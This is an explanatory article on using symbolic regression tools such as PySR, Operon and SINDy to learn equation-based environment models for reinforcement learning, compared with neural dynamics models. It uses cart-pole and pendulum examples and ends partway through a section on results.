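# Symbolic regression for environment models in reinforcement learning, compared with neural dynamics models

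## What does it mean to learn an environment model as an equation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and learning means adjusting it to earn as much reward as possible over time. Most methods discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards.

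Model-free methods learn a policy directly from experience. They are general, but they need a great deal of experience, and on a physical robot every step takes time and wears the hardware. A model-based agent learns an environment model (or dynamics model), a function that predicts the next state, and sometimes the reward, from the current state and action. It fits this function to transitions, each a record of a state, the action taken and the state that followed. Learning a model can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) reported that their model-based agent learned to control half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with an eighth of the samples that a leading model-free method needed.

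Environment models are usually neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights. An equation model instead uses explicit formulas, one per state variable, and symbolic regression is the method that finds them.

### The cart-pole

The cart-pole is the usual first test for both kinds of model. A pole swings freely on a hinge attached to a cart, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents the standard benchmark version, in which the track has no friction and the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

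The true laws of motion fit on a few lines. Write x and v for the cart's position and velocity, θ and ω for the pole's angle from the vertical and its angular velocity, and F for the force on the cart. M is the cart's mass, m the pole's mass, l half the pole's length and g the acceleration of gravity. Two accelerations share a common term q:

q = (F + m l ω² sin θ) / (M + m)

The pole's angular acceleration α and the cart's acceleration a are then

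α = (g sin θ − q cos θ) / (l · (4/3 − m cos² θ / (M + m)))

a = q − m l α cos θ / (M + m)

The simulator advances in steps of τ seconds by Euler's method, which treats the rates of change as constant during the step. With a prime for the next state:

x′ = x + τv

v′ = v + τa

θ′ = θ + τω

ω′ = ω + τα

Anderson's *multilayer pole*, an early C program for learning this task, sets M = 1.0, m = 0.1, l = 0.5, g = 9.8 and τ = 0.02, with a push of ±10. *Why CartPole?*, a teaching demo from Imperial College London, lists the same values in kilograms, metres, seconds and newtons, and confirms that 0.5 m is half the pole's length, so the whole pole is one metre long. This matters because the 4/3 in the formula is correct for a uniform rod only when l is the half-length.

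Suppose the cart is at rest with the pole exactly upright, and the agent pushes right with 10 newtons. The formulas give a cart acceleration of about 9.76 metres per second squared and a pole acceleration of about −14.6 radians per second squared. One step later, the cart moves at 0.195 metres per second and the pole tips backwards at 0.293 radians per second. The position and angle have not changed, because Euler's method updates them with the old velocities, which were zero. Of the four formulas a learner has to find, the two for position and angle are therefore trivial, and the hard part is finding the two for velocity.

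### The model-based loop

A model-based agent repeats a cycle. It acts in the real environment with its current policy and stores the transitions, fits the environment model to all the transitions stored so far, and uses the model to improve the policy. It has to repeat the cycle because a better policy visits different states. An agent that has always dropped the pole has no data on what happens when the pole stays up for ten seconds, and a model fitted to its early failures may be badly wrong there.

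An agent can use the model in two main ways. It can plan by trying out candidate action sequences in the model before each action and picking the sequence with the highest predicted reward. It can also use the model to generate synthetic transitions and train an ordinary model-free learner on them as if they had come from the real environment. Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithm already did this in 1990 with single-step rollouts.

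Both uses rely on rollouts, in which the model's prediction for one step becomes its input for the next, and here small errors grow. Let ε be the error bound, the largest difference between the model's one-step prediction and the real next state. Let L be the factor by which one step can stretch a gap between two nearby states. After the first step the prediction is off by at most ε. The second step stretches that gap to Lε and adds a fresh ε. After k steps the gap can reach

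ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = ε · (L^k − 1) / (L − 1)

When L is below 1 the sum stays bounded however long the rollout. An upright pole is the opposite case, because any lean makes it lean further. From the equations above, a small gap in the direction in which the pole falls grows by a factor of about 1.079 per step. If the model errs by ε in that direction every time, the prediction is off by roughly 6ε after five steps and by roughly 560ε after fifty, which is one second of simulated time. (That is for a fixed sequence of pushes. A policy that reacts to the lean damps the growth.)

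A poor model does further damage because the agent optimises against it. Among thousands of candidate plans, some score well only because the model is wrong about them, and an optimiser picks those. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) bounded how much return an agent can lose this way. The loss in their bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that affect the agent's return. For γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, and the factor is 10,000. They then considered short rollouts of k steps that branch off from real, recorded states. Their first bound for these was best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. But it relied on a pessimistic assumption about how fast the model's error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. When they measured this in trained networks, the error grew more slowly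 with larger training sets. With a measured rate in the bound, a short rollout is better than none if the model is accurate enough.

### Neural environment models

Chua and colleagues designed PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) to address a known weakness of neural networks, which can represent complicated dynamics but overfit small datasets like those a model-based agent starts with. PETS trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. Every network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance captures noise in the environment, while disagreement among the networks marks regions with too little data. To plan, the agent makes several simulated copies of the current state, uses the networks to move each one forward under a candidate action sequence, and averages the predicted reward. It then draws new candidates close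 to those that scored well and repeats the process. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again from the state it actually reaches, which limits the harm from errors late in the rollout. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses PETS as the basis for a newer algorithm.

Janner and colleagues kept the ensemble but used it to generate training data instead of planning at decision time. Their method, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), picks random states from the real data, runs the current policy in the model for a few steps from each, and stores the results as training data for soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm. Each step uses a network picked at random from the ensemble. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once the model is good enough, synthetic transitions often outnumber real ones by a factor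 of 5 to 20 in the policy's updates, but the real ones remain essential for counteracting the model's bias.

PETS and MBPO predict the state variables themselves. This works for joint angles and speeds, but poorly for a camera image with tens of thousands of pixels. A second family of neural models therefore predicts in a latent space. An encoder network compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers, and another network predicts how that list changes under an action. DreamerV3, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains its encoder together with a decoder that reconstructs the observation from the latent state. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode continues. The policy then learns from rollouts entirely in the latent space. TD-MPC2, from Nicklas Hansen and colleagues, drops the decoder and trains the latent state to predict only the next latent state, the reward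 and the long-run return. At decision time, it plans a few steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of the return beyond that horizon. In both systems, the meaning of the latent numbers depends only on training. None of them has to correspond to a physical quantity such as the angle of a pole, which makes it hard to write the dynamics as a formula that a physicist would recognise.

### Symbolic regression

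Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a form chosen in advance. Fitting a straight line adjusts two coefficients, and training a neural network adjusts only the weights, after the designer has fixed the number of layers and how they connect. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. The user supplies building blocks such as addition, multiplication, sine and cosine, and the program looks for a short formula that combines them with constants to fit the data. Most tools search by genetic programming, which improves a population of formulas through selection, mutation and recombination.

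An example comes from Derner, Kubalík and colleagues (2019), in *Constructing Parsimonious Analytic Models for Dynamic Systems via Symbolic Regression*. They simulated a motor-driven pendulum with angle φ, angular velocity ω and motor voltage u, and gave the search 20 transitions. For the next angular velocity it returned, with the constants rounded,

ω′ = 0.910ω − 0.237 sign(ω) + 1.573u − 6.317 sin φ

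plus a leftover constant of about one billionth. These are the four terms of the simulator's own equation, and the full constants agree with the true ones to about seven decimal places. For comparison they also trained a neural network on a pendulum dataset. It had a single hidden layer of 40 neurons, a small network by any standard, and that already means two hundred or more weights.

The pendulum experiment was a somewhat favourable test. The data had no noise, the list of building blocks contained every function the answer needed, and the simulator used Euler's method, which makes the one-step formula as short as the underlying law of motion. When Derner and colleagues generated the data with a more accurate integration scheme, the search produced substantially more complicated formulas. A real pendulum's acceleration may obey a short law while its exact state 0.05 seconds later has no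 short expression, in which case the search can only find an approximation. The standard cart-pole is also a favourable case because it is simulated with Euler's method.

In *Data-driven Construction of Symbolic Process Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Derner, Kubalík and Babuška (2018) used symbolic regression to model a simulated mobile robot and both a simulated and a real pendulum. They computed a policy from the learned formulas and also proposed using them to generate Dyna-style training data. A second 2018 paper, *Reinforcement learning with symbolic input-output models*, extended the approach to models that predict a system's outputs instead of its full state. Both papers predate *Symbolic-Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 workshop paper in which Kamienny and Lamprier wrote that to their knowledge they were the first to consider symbolic regression for model-based reinforcement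 learning.

Grosman and Lewin (2002), in *Automated nonlinear model predictive control using genetic programming*, evolved dynamic models of a mixing tank and a liquid-liquid extraction column and used them to plan control actions in simulation. Chemical engineers would not have called that reinforcement learning, but the environment model and its use for planning are the same. The Czech and Dutch group nevertheless also claimed priority, writing in 2019 that they knew of no earlier report of a symbolic-regression process model in any model-based control method. Kamienny and Lamprier's contribution was to replace the networks in PETS with formulas and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged, which allows a like-for-like comparison of the two kinds of model.

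*Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues, 2019) addresses a different problem, despite its similar title. It assumes the environment model is given and searches for a formula for the value function, the return an agent can expect from each state.

Equation models are appealing because they are small. A formula with four constants should need few transitions to fit. A person can compare its terms with known physics, and a verification tool that has to bound every possible next state has only a handful of operations to analyze. However, such formulas can describe only a limited range of systems. The cart-pole suits them because it has four named physical variables and follows short, smooth laws. Kamienny and Lamprier tested only deterministic environments, and they listed raw pixels, systems with many outputs and the representation of uncertainty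 as remaining challenges for symbolic regression.

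## How do symbolic regression tools find the equations?

Symbolic regression tools differ mainly in how they come up with candidate formulas. The pendulum from Gym, a widely used collection of test environments for reinforcement learning, is small enough to show how each of them works. The agent applies a torque u at the hinge to swing the pendulum up and balance it. Let φ be the angle from the upright position and ω the angular velocity. Limits aside, the next velocity is

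ω′ = ω + 0.75 sin φ + 0.15u

*Model-based Policy Optimization using Symbolic World Model* (Gorodetskiy, Mironov and Panov, 2024) gives the full rule. The simulator multiplies an acceleration of 15 sin φ + 3u by a time step of 0.05 seconds, which gives the two constants, 0.75 and 0.15. It also caps the torque at 2 and the velocity at 8 in either direction. The tool receives only columns of numbers for φ, ω, u and ω′, without the rule or the caps.

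### Genetic programming

Genetic programming stores each formula as an expression tree, with operators as inner nodes and variables or constants as leaves. The tree for the pendulum's velocity has ten nodes:

```
+
├── +
│   ├── ω
│   └── ×
│       ├── 0.75
│       └── sin
│           └── φ
└── ×
    ├── 0.15
    └── u
```

Before the search starts, the user lists the operators it may use. *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) gives a typical list for the tool Operon: the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, the exponential and the square. Without sine, the search could only approximate the pendulum's motion with other functions, such as polynomials. But a long list makes the search harder, because the number of possible trees grows very fast with the number of operators.

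The search begins with a population of random formulas. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes the procedure in PySR, a popular open-source tool. By default, PySR starts with 40 populations of 1,000 tiny formulas, such as 3.2 + u. To select a parent, it draws 12 formulas at random from one population and ranks them by error. It picks the best one with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it discards that one from the draw and gives the next best the same chance. This lets some mediocre formulas become parents, which helps because they can still contain useful parts.

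Mutation copies the winner and alters the copy. PySR may rescale a constant, swap an operator for another with the same number of inputs (such as sine for cosine), insert a node, cut off a branch, or start again with a new random formula. Crossover, which PySR uses in only 1% of its steps, exchanges a branch between two winners. For example, replacing the branch u·u in ω + u·u with 0.75 sin φ from another formula gives ω + 0.75 sin φ, which is most of the pendulum law.

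Random changes are a poor way to find constants. Suppose the search has the right shape but the constants 2 and −1 in place of 0.75 and 0.15. With angles spread evenly around the circle and torques spread evenly between −2 and 2, that formula has a root-mean-square error of 1.6 rad/s. The formula ω′ = ω, which ignores both gravity and the motor, has an error of only 0.56, so selection would favour it and discard the right shape. Modern tools therefore hold the tree fixed and fit its constants numerically, using derivatives of the squared error to move them towards the minimum. PySR does this with BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of the error from successive gradients. Operon uses the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which is designed for errors that are sums of squares. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 tools for a new edition of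 SRBench, the field's main benchmark, and found that most of the top performers tune their constants with methods of this kind.

The output is a list of formulas, the most accurate one found at each level of complexity. After removing every formula that a simpler one matches or beats, what remains is the Pareto front. For the pendulum it might include these, with errors calculated for the same spread of angles and torques and no noise:

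| Nodes | Formula for ω′ | Error (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ω | 0.56 |
| 4 | ω + sin φ | 0.25 |
| 6 | ω + 0.75 sin φ | 0.17 |
| 10 | ω + 0.75 sin φ + 0.15u | 0 |

The choice is easy in this example. With noisy data, no formula reaches zero error, and longer formulas keep reducing the error slightly by fitting the noise, so the user looks for the point where extra nodes stop improving accuracy much. A front can also contain physically implausible formulas. For example, the five-node formula ω + sin(sin φ) has an error of 0.20 because sin(sin φ) happens to resemble 0.75 sin φ. PySR lets users forbid nesting one sine inside another.

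### How PySR and Operon differ

PySR repeatedly evolves a population of formulas, by default for 300,000 steps, then simplifies them algebraically and tunes their constants. Cranmer explains that PySR simplifies so rarely because some formulas can be reached only through a redundant one. For example, x·x − x·x would simplify to zero, but one mutation turns it into x·x − x·y. New formulas replace the oldest in the population, however good the old ones are, which keeps an early high-scoring formula from taking over. PySR also penalises the formula sizes that have recently been most common, so that both short and long candidates stay in the search. Good formulas occasionally migrate from one population to another.

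Operon is a C++ program whose main strength is speed. *Operon C++* (Burlacu, Kronberger and Kommenda, 2020) describes a design in which each processor thread produces its own new formulas. The program stores each tree as a flat array. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) explains that this makes crossover fast, because a branch is a range of the array. According to Operon's documentation, each node takes 40 bytes, so a million formulas the size of the pendulum law fit into 400 megabytes. Operon also fits the constants while it evaluates each candidate, so every new shape is judged with constants close to its best ones. In PySR, a new shape may have to survive many rounds of selection before its constants are that good.

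PySR's advantage for environment models is that it accepts any function the user can write as an operator, including functions with jumps or corners, such as those needed to cap the pendulum's torque and speed. Operon lacked this option in Cranmer's 2023 feature comparison, but it handles large datasets better. *CMBolic* (2026), a cosmology paper, reports that PySR worked well only on much smaller datasets than the project needed, and that only Operon was efficient enough to reach a reasonable fit.

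### SINDy

SINDy avoids the search over trees. The user writes down a library of candidate terms, and the method decides which to keep and with what coefficients. Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*, set out the standard version. Take m measurements of n state variables and stack them in a matrix X with m rows and n columns. Let Ẋ hold the corresponding rates of change. The library matrix Θ(X) has one row per measurement and one column for each of the l candidate terms, for example 1, φ, ω, ω² and sin φ, each evaluated on the data. SINDy then looks for a coefficient matrix Ξ, with l rows and n columns, such that

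Ẋ ≈ Θ(X) Ξ

Each column of Ξ contains the coefficients of the equation for one state variable. The central assumption is that Ξ is sparse, meaning most of its entries are exactly zero, because most physical laws have only a few terms.

The original algorithm, sequentially thresholded least squares, handles one column ξ at a time. It first finds the ordinary least-squares solution, minimising ‖ẋ − Θ(X) ξ‖², where ẋ is the matching column of Ẋ. This solution usually gives every term a nonzero coefficient. The algorithm then sets every coefficient with absolute value below a threshold λ to zero, refits the others, and repeats both steps until the set of remaining terms stops changing.

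An agent's environment also responds to actions, so the version with control inputs adds them to the library:

Ẋ ≈ Θ(X, U) Ξ

U holds the recorded actions, and the library can now contain terms such as u, ωu or u². The regression is unchanged. Replacing Ẋ with the matrix of next states gives an environment model. Arora, da Silva and Moss (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy*, point out that an agent's stored transitions already have the form the method needs. Their library for the Gym pendulum had 99 coefficients, and 10 ended up non-zero.

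Using next states also avoids the need for rates of change, which sensors rarely measure. Computing them from noisy readings magnifies the noise. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a sine-wave disturbance of amplitude A and frequency f (in radians per second), whose derivative has amplitude A·f. A wobble of 0.01 radians at 100 radians per second therefore becomes an error of 1 rad/s. Where derivatives are unavoidable, users can smooth the data first or use a weak form of SINDy that works with integrals over short periods. Another variant, Ensemble-SINDy, fits many models to random resamples of the data and takes the mean or median of their coefficients. It also records how often each term appears in the fitted models, which is a rough measure of the term's reliability.

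SINDy can only weight the terms in its library. It cannot adjust a constant inside a function, such as the 2.3 in sin(2.3φ), or build a quotient like the one in the cart-pole's equations unless the user supplies the whole quotient as a term. How well SINDy works also depends on the choice of coordinates. Gym gives the pendulum's position as cos φ and sin φ. In those coordinates, the velocity rule needs no library functions because sin φ is already a column of the data, but the rules for the next cosine and sine are complicated. With φ as the state, the velocity rule needs a sine and the angle rule is trivial. Li and colleagues advise converting to the natural coordinates before fitting when they are known.

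### Fitting the pendulum

The following table shows what SINDy does for the pendulum's velocity with eight library terms and a threshold of 0.05. The numbers are invented to illustrate a case with a few hundred slightly noisy transitions and angles from all around the circle.

| Term | First least-squares fit | After thresholding and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0 |
| φ | −0.012 | 0 |
| ω | 0.998 | 1.000 |
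| u | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| sin φ | 0.774 | 0.751 |
| cos φ | −0.006 | 0 |
| φ² | 0.001 | 0 |
| ωu | −0.002 | 0 |

The first fit is already accurate, but it gives small weights to terms that are not in the true equation. One of these terms is φ, whose slightly negative weight offsets a coefficient of sin φ that is too large. Refitting without φ moves the coefficient of sin φ back towards its true value of 0.75.

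A threshold that is too high deletes terms the model needs. With λ = 0.2, the algorithm would also delete the torque term, and the agent's actions would have no effect in the model. The right threshold also depends on the units. If the torque column were in thousandths of a newton-metre, its correct coefficient would be 0.00015, and even a threshold of 0.05 would remove it. Li and colleagues recommend rescaling the library columns when their magnitudes differ a lot.

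No threshold can make up for data from too narrow a range. If every recorded angle lies within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of upright, 0.75 sin φ and 0.75φ differ by at most 0.000125 rad/s, so the data contain almost no evidence about which formula is right. At 2 radians, the formulas give 0.68 and 1.5, so their predictions of the next velocity differ by about 0.82 rad/s. With angles spread evenly over the narrow range and velocity noise of 0.01 rad/s, it would take about 1.1 million transitions to tell the formulas apart at two standard errors. The number of transitions needed is inversely proportional to the sixth power of the range, so with angles up to 0.5 radians, about 70 are enough.

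A library that contains both φ and sin φ does even worse on the narrow data because the two columns are almost identical. Least squares can return, for example, 5.75φ − 5 sin φ, which is within 0.001 rad/s of the truth for every recorded angle. With 1,000 transitions, each coefficient has a standard error of about 12, so such a result would be ordinary. At 2 radians, this equation predicts that gravity changes the velocity by 6.95 rad/s, about ten times the true value. Thresholding removes neither term because both coefficients are large. Li and colleagues call such a library ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the data cause large changes in the coefficients.

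Genetic programming has a similar problem. The formula ω + 0.75φ + 0.15u has nine nodes, one fewer than the true law, and fits the narrow data equally well, so a search that prefers simpler formulas will choose it over the true law. This kind of error can be harmless. Arora and colleagues deliberately replaced sin θ with θ when they modelled the cart-pole, because the episode ends at 12 degrees, where the two differ by less than 1%. But a pendulum that has to swing up from the bottom passes through every angle, and a model fitted only to data from balancing will give the agent wrong predictions as soon as the pendulum falls.

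### Transformers, equation learners and language models

A pre-trained transformer learns to find formulas before it sees the dataset, whereas genetic programming and SINDy start from scratch each time. Its developers generate a very large number of random formulas, sample data points from each, and train the network to write down the formula when given the points. The network writes one symbol at a time, as a language model writes text. The best-known system of this kind is E2E, by Kamienny and colleagues (2022). On a new dataset, E2E proposes several candidate formulas within seconds, and BFGS then tunes their constants. Gorodetskiy and colleagues used E2E to build environment models. In a small test on 100 points from the formula 2πx + y², the tuning step raised R², the share of the variance that a formula explains, by about 0.2.

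A pre-trained network does well only on data like its training data. With the general-purpose weights, Gorodetskiy and colleagues found no structural similarity between the generated formulas and the true dynamics. They then trained a transformer on the pendulum alone, using 5,000 trajectories of 50 steps, and it produced the exact law, including the caps. That training used 250,000 transitions from the environment the transformer was supposed to model. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) shows the same weakness in a simpler case. Three pre-trained systems could recover x² from points placed as in their training data, but their success rates dropped sharply when the points were shifted along the axis.

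The equation learner, or EQL, searches for a formula by ordinary neural-network training. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, then passes them through units that compute a sine, a cosine or the product of two sums, or leave the value unchanged. The pendulum needs only one layer, with a sine unit that receives φ and a unit that passes on ω + 0.15u unchanged. The output adds 0.75 times the sine to that value. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero during training, and the user reads the formula off the connections that remain. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which developed the method, used it for planning on a cart-pendulum that learned to swing up after two random rollouts. The choice of layers and units limits which formulas the network can represent. Gradient descent can also settle on a network that fits well but does not correspond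 to any short formula.

Language models can also propose candidate formulas. LLM-SR, published by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues in 2025, gives a language model a description of the problem and its variables, together with the best formulas so far. The model writes new candidates as short programs with blanks for the constants. A numerical optimiser fills in the blanks, and the scores determine which candidates appear in later prompts. This is close to genetic programming, except that the mutations come from a model trained on physics textbooks. If the prompt says that u is a torque on a pendulum, the model will probably suggest a sine immediately. DrSR, a successor from the same year, adds an analysis of the data and notes on which earlier attempts worked.

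Symbolic regression tools that use a language model are hard to evaluate because the model may reproduce a famous equation from its training data. LLM-SRBench, a 2025 benchmark with 240 tasks, therefore uses new and altered equations that are less likely to appear in that data. A reproduced pendulum law would still be useful to an agent, but the benchmark is closer to cases where a robot has an unusual joint or an unknown kind of friction.

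### How the tools compare

Benchmarks differ in what counts as finding the equation. Kahlmeyer and colleagues require the same function up to a constant offset or factor, and Cranmer checked formulas by eye. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) first compared formulas with algebra software, but the software missed too many correct answers written in an unfamiliar form. The paper instead accepted any formula with an R² above 0.99 on noise-free test data.

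That last criterion would be misleading for an environment model. If the pendulum's velocities are spread evenly between −8 and 8, the formula ω + sin φ reaches an R² of 0.997 even though it omits the torque. The score is high because the next velocity is usually close to the current one. When the same formula is scored on the change in velocity, ω′ − ω, its R² drops to about 0.80. Fitting and scoring the change is therefore safer.

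ERBench is a much stricter test, running every tool at its default settings on 1,000 secret formulas. *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 tools three hours for each of 50 tasks. Its accuracy score runs from 0 to 100 and rises by about seven points each time the squared error falls by a factor of ten. Its formula score gives full marks if a language model judges the formula equivalent to the true one, and up to half marks for a partial match.

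| Tool | How it proposes formulas | Exact recovery (ERBench) | Accuracy (SymbolicArena) | Formula score (SymbolicArena) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | genetic programming | 29% | 70 | 45 |
| Operon | genetic programming | 0% | 39 | 25 |
| DSR/DSO | network trained by reinforcement learning during the search | 0% | 39 | 43 |
| E2E | pre-trained transformer | 0% | 57 | 30 |
| LLM-SR | language model | not tested | 43 | 36 |

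PySR is the strongest of these tools on every measure. Across all 15 tools, a tree-search method called iMCTS had the best accuracy, at 78, and FePySR, a hybrid, had the best formula score, at 48. DrSR had a formula score of 40, slightly above LLM-SR's, and about the same accuracy. The scores of these two depend on the language model they use, so they will go out of date sooner than those of a fixed algorithm. E2E fits the data better than LLM-SR but finds fewer of the right formulas. Operon is poor at recovering formulas, perhaps because it attaches an adjustable weight to every variable. This helps it fit the data, but a weight of 1.003 where the true formula has none is enough to fail a strict comparison.

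The length of the true formula matters most. On physics equations from Richard Feynman's lectures, Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. The pendulum's velocity rule has five operators. The cart-pole's rule for the pole's velocity still has about 16 after merging its constants, so exact recovery would be unusual, and a good approximation is the realistic goal. Having little data reduced recovery much less. On 40 of the Feynman equations, PySR recovered 96.5% with only five samples per input variable and 100% with 80.

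For the 2025 edition of SRBench, Aldeia and colleagues ran each of 25 tools 30 times on 24 datasets, and no tool won overall. Half of the datasets concern known scientific laws and empirical relationships, some with fewer than ten data points. Only ITEA retrieved any of these laws, and it retrieved just one, the relation between a pulsating star's period and its brightness. In 2023, Cranmer had tested tools on nine laws, including several of the same ones, and reported that PySR found seven in every trial, while E2E and the equation learner found none. Cranmer is PySR's author, and acknowledged that developers are more likely to run their own tool without crashes. He also counted a success if the right formula appeared anywhere on the Pareto front. Aldeia and colleagues standardised all their data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This is routine for neural networks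 but makes many laws longer. For example, sin φ becomes sin(aφ + b) when the angle is standardised. Keeping physical units is usually better for equation models.

Published results conflict on how noise affects recovery. In ERBench, PySR's recovery rate declines steadily as noise increases. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) instead found that the rates of PySR and another genetic programming tool, GP-GOMEA, dropped towards 0% with any noise, and suggested that tools guided only by fitting error end up fitting the noise. Part of the disagreement may lie in how each benchmark treats constants, since fitting noisy data never gives a constant of exactly 0.75. *Func-JEPA* (2026) reports exact recovery separately from a looser test that accepts any sufficiently close function. On the exact test, its pre-trained model recovered 76% of 50 formulas without noise and 62% with 1% noise, while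 none of six rival methods exceeded 6%. That test favoured the model because the true constants were fractions, which it is built to produce, while its rivals return decimals. On the looser test, it still led by 74% to 18% at 1% noise. The looser test is the relevant one for an agent, because a constant that is off by half a percent changes the pendulum's predicted velocity by less than 0.004 rad/s per step, whereas a missing torque term makes the model useless for planning.

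Running times range from seconds to hours. Of the 15 tools Zhang and colleagues compared, LLM-SR took the longest to approach its own best result. *GENSR* (2026) lists about 50 minutes for Operon on a collection of real-world datasets and 2 hours 40 minutes for GP-GOMEA. Operon's formulas were more accurate, with an average R² of 0.79 against 0.74, but more than twice as long, at 66 nodes against 30. Comparisons of speed and accuracy depend on the settings. *SRCO* (2026) allowed PySR 25 seconds and ten operators, but allowed Operon three seconds and only the four arithmetic operations, so Operon could not have written the pendulum law.

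ERBench, SymbolicArena and the 2025 SRBench do not include SINDy, probably because its result depends so heavily on the library that the user supplies. *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (Mower, Zong and Bou-Ammar, 2025) found that symbolic regression generalised substantially better than a SINDy-style fit on data from a real robot arm. But SINDy only has to solve a few least-squares problems, which takes a fraction of a second for a library of this size. An agent can therefore refit it after every episode, while an hour-long search has to run in the background or only occasionally.

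## Does an agent with an equation model learn from less data?

Agents with equation models usually learn from less data on small mechanical systems. In published comparisons, they needed 4 to 500 times fewer real transitions, depending on the task and the competing method, though on one task they needed no fewer than the better competing methods. Much of this variation comes from how each agent fits its equations, how long it trains in the resulting model, and how strong the competing methods were.

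### Fitting equations during learning

Most symbolic regression tools predict a single number, so the agent runs one regression per state variable. Derner and colleagues needed 14 for a simulated walking robot, whose state consists of seven angles and seven angular velocities. Each search took up to 20 minutes on a single processor core, so a full model takes up to 4 hours and 40 minutes on one core, or up to 20 minutes on 14. Running the searches separately also duplicates work. In the cart-pole, both accelerations contain the same term q, and each search has to find it from scratch. Gorodetskiy and colleagues list this duplication among the limitations of their method.

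The user also has to choose whether the regression predicts the next state, the change in the state, or its rate of change. *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024) predicts the next state, because a model of the rate of change needs an extra integration at every simulated step. With short time steps, this choice makes the model sensitive to SINDy's threshold, which removes terms with small coefficients. The paper's main task, in which a cart has to swing up a hanging pole and balance it, runs at 100 steps per second, so the rule for the cart's next position is x′ = x + 0.01v, where v is its velocity. The coefficient 0.01 is just above the paper's threshold of 0.007. A threshold of 0.02 would delete the velocity term, and the simulated cart would never move. In a regression on the rate of change, the same term has a coefficient of 1.

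Researchers often have to prepare the state variables by hand. For the Gym pendulum, Gorodetskiy and colleagues wrote a function that converts the observed sine and cosine into an angle for the model, while the policy still receives the original observations. For Reacher, a two-link arm that has to touch a target, they also added hand-designed controllers for the joint positions to make the dynamics easier to learn. Zolman and colleagues kept the sine and cosine but rescaled both after every simulated step, because a learned model lets them drift off the unit circle. When sensors cannot measure the whole state, a model can use past measurements instead. Derner and colleagues predicted the walking robot's angles from recent angles and motor voltages, without the angular velocities. This halved the number of searches and in most cases raised the error only slightly.

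Ensembles help with small datasets, as they do in PETS. Kamienny and Lamprier fitted seven models and planned with the best three. Zolman and colleagues fitted 20 SINDy models and used the median of each coefficient. The 20 models also give an estimate of the uncertainty. Let Θ(x) be the row of library terms evaluated at a state and action x, and let C be the covariance matrix of one equation's coefficients across the ensemble. The variance of that equation's prediction is then

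Var = Θ(x) C Θ(x)ᵀ

In their swing-up runs, the variance was low in a narrow band of states that the agent had already visited and higher elsewhere. They used the variance only to inspect the models, but suggest that it could also guide exploration.

The agent also needs a schedule for refitting its model. Arora and colleagues fitted their SINDy model only once. Zolman and colleagues compared 16 schedules on the swing-up task, with 250 to 2,000 new real steps and 5 to 40 policy updates on simulated data between refits. Nearly all schedules reached about the same final reward. Learning speed depended mostly on the ratio of real steps to policy updates, so refitting every 500 steps after 10 updates worked about as well as refitting every 1,000 steps after 20. The exception was the most extreme schedule, with 250 steps and 40 updates, which performed worst, probably because the policy had adapted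 too closely to a model that was still wrong.

New data can make a model worse. Kamienny and Lamprier saw their model's error fluctuate as the agent improved, because a good cart-pole policy produces almost only transitions in which the pole is standing still. Zolman and colleagues guarded against this by keeping all of the initial random data and discarding only the oldest data from the learned policy. They also reset the simulation whenever a variable left a fixed range, because polynomial models easily produce values that grow without limit. When a transformer generates the formulas, according to Gorodetskiy and colleagues, each new formula is independent of the last one, so a refit can suddenly degrade a model that was working.

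### Results with genetic programming

Derner and colleagues began with a noise-free simulation of a two-wheeled robot. Its state is a position (x, y) and a heading φ, and the true rule for x adds 0.05 times the forward speed times cos φ at each step. With 20 transitions, the median error over 30 searches was below 0.0000001 for x and φ, but 0.49 metres for y, whose rule has the same form with a sine. So 20 transitions were enough only when the search happened to go well. With 50 transitions, the median error for y was as small as for x and φ.

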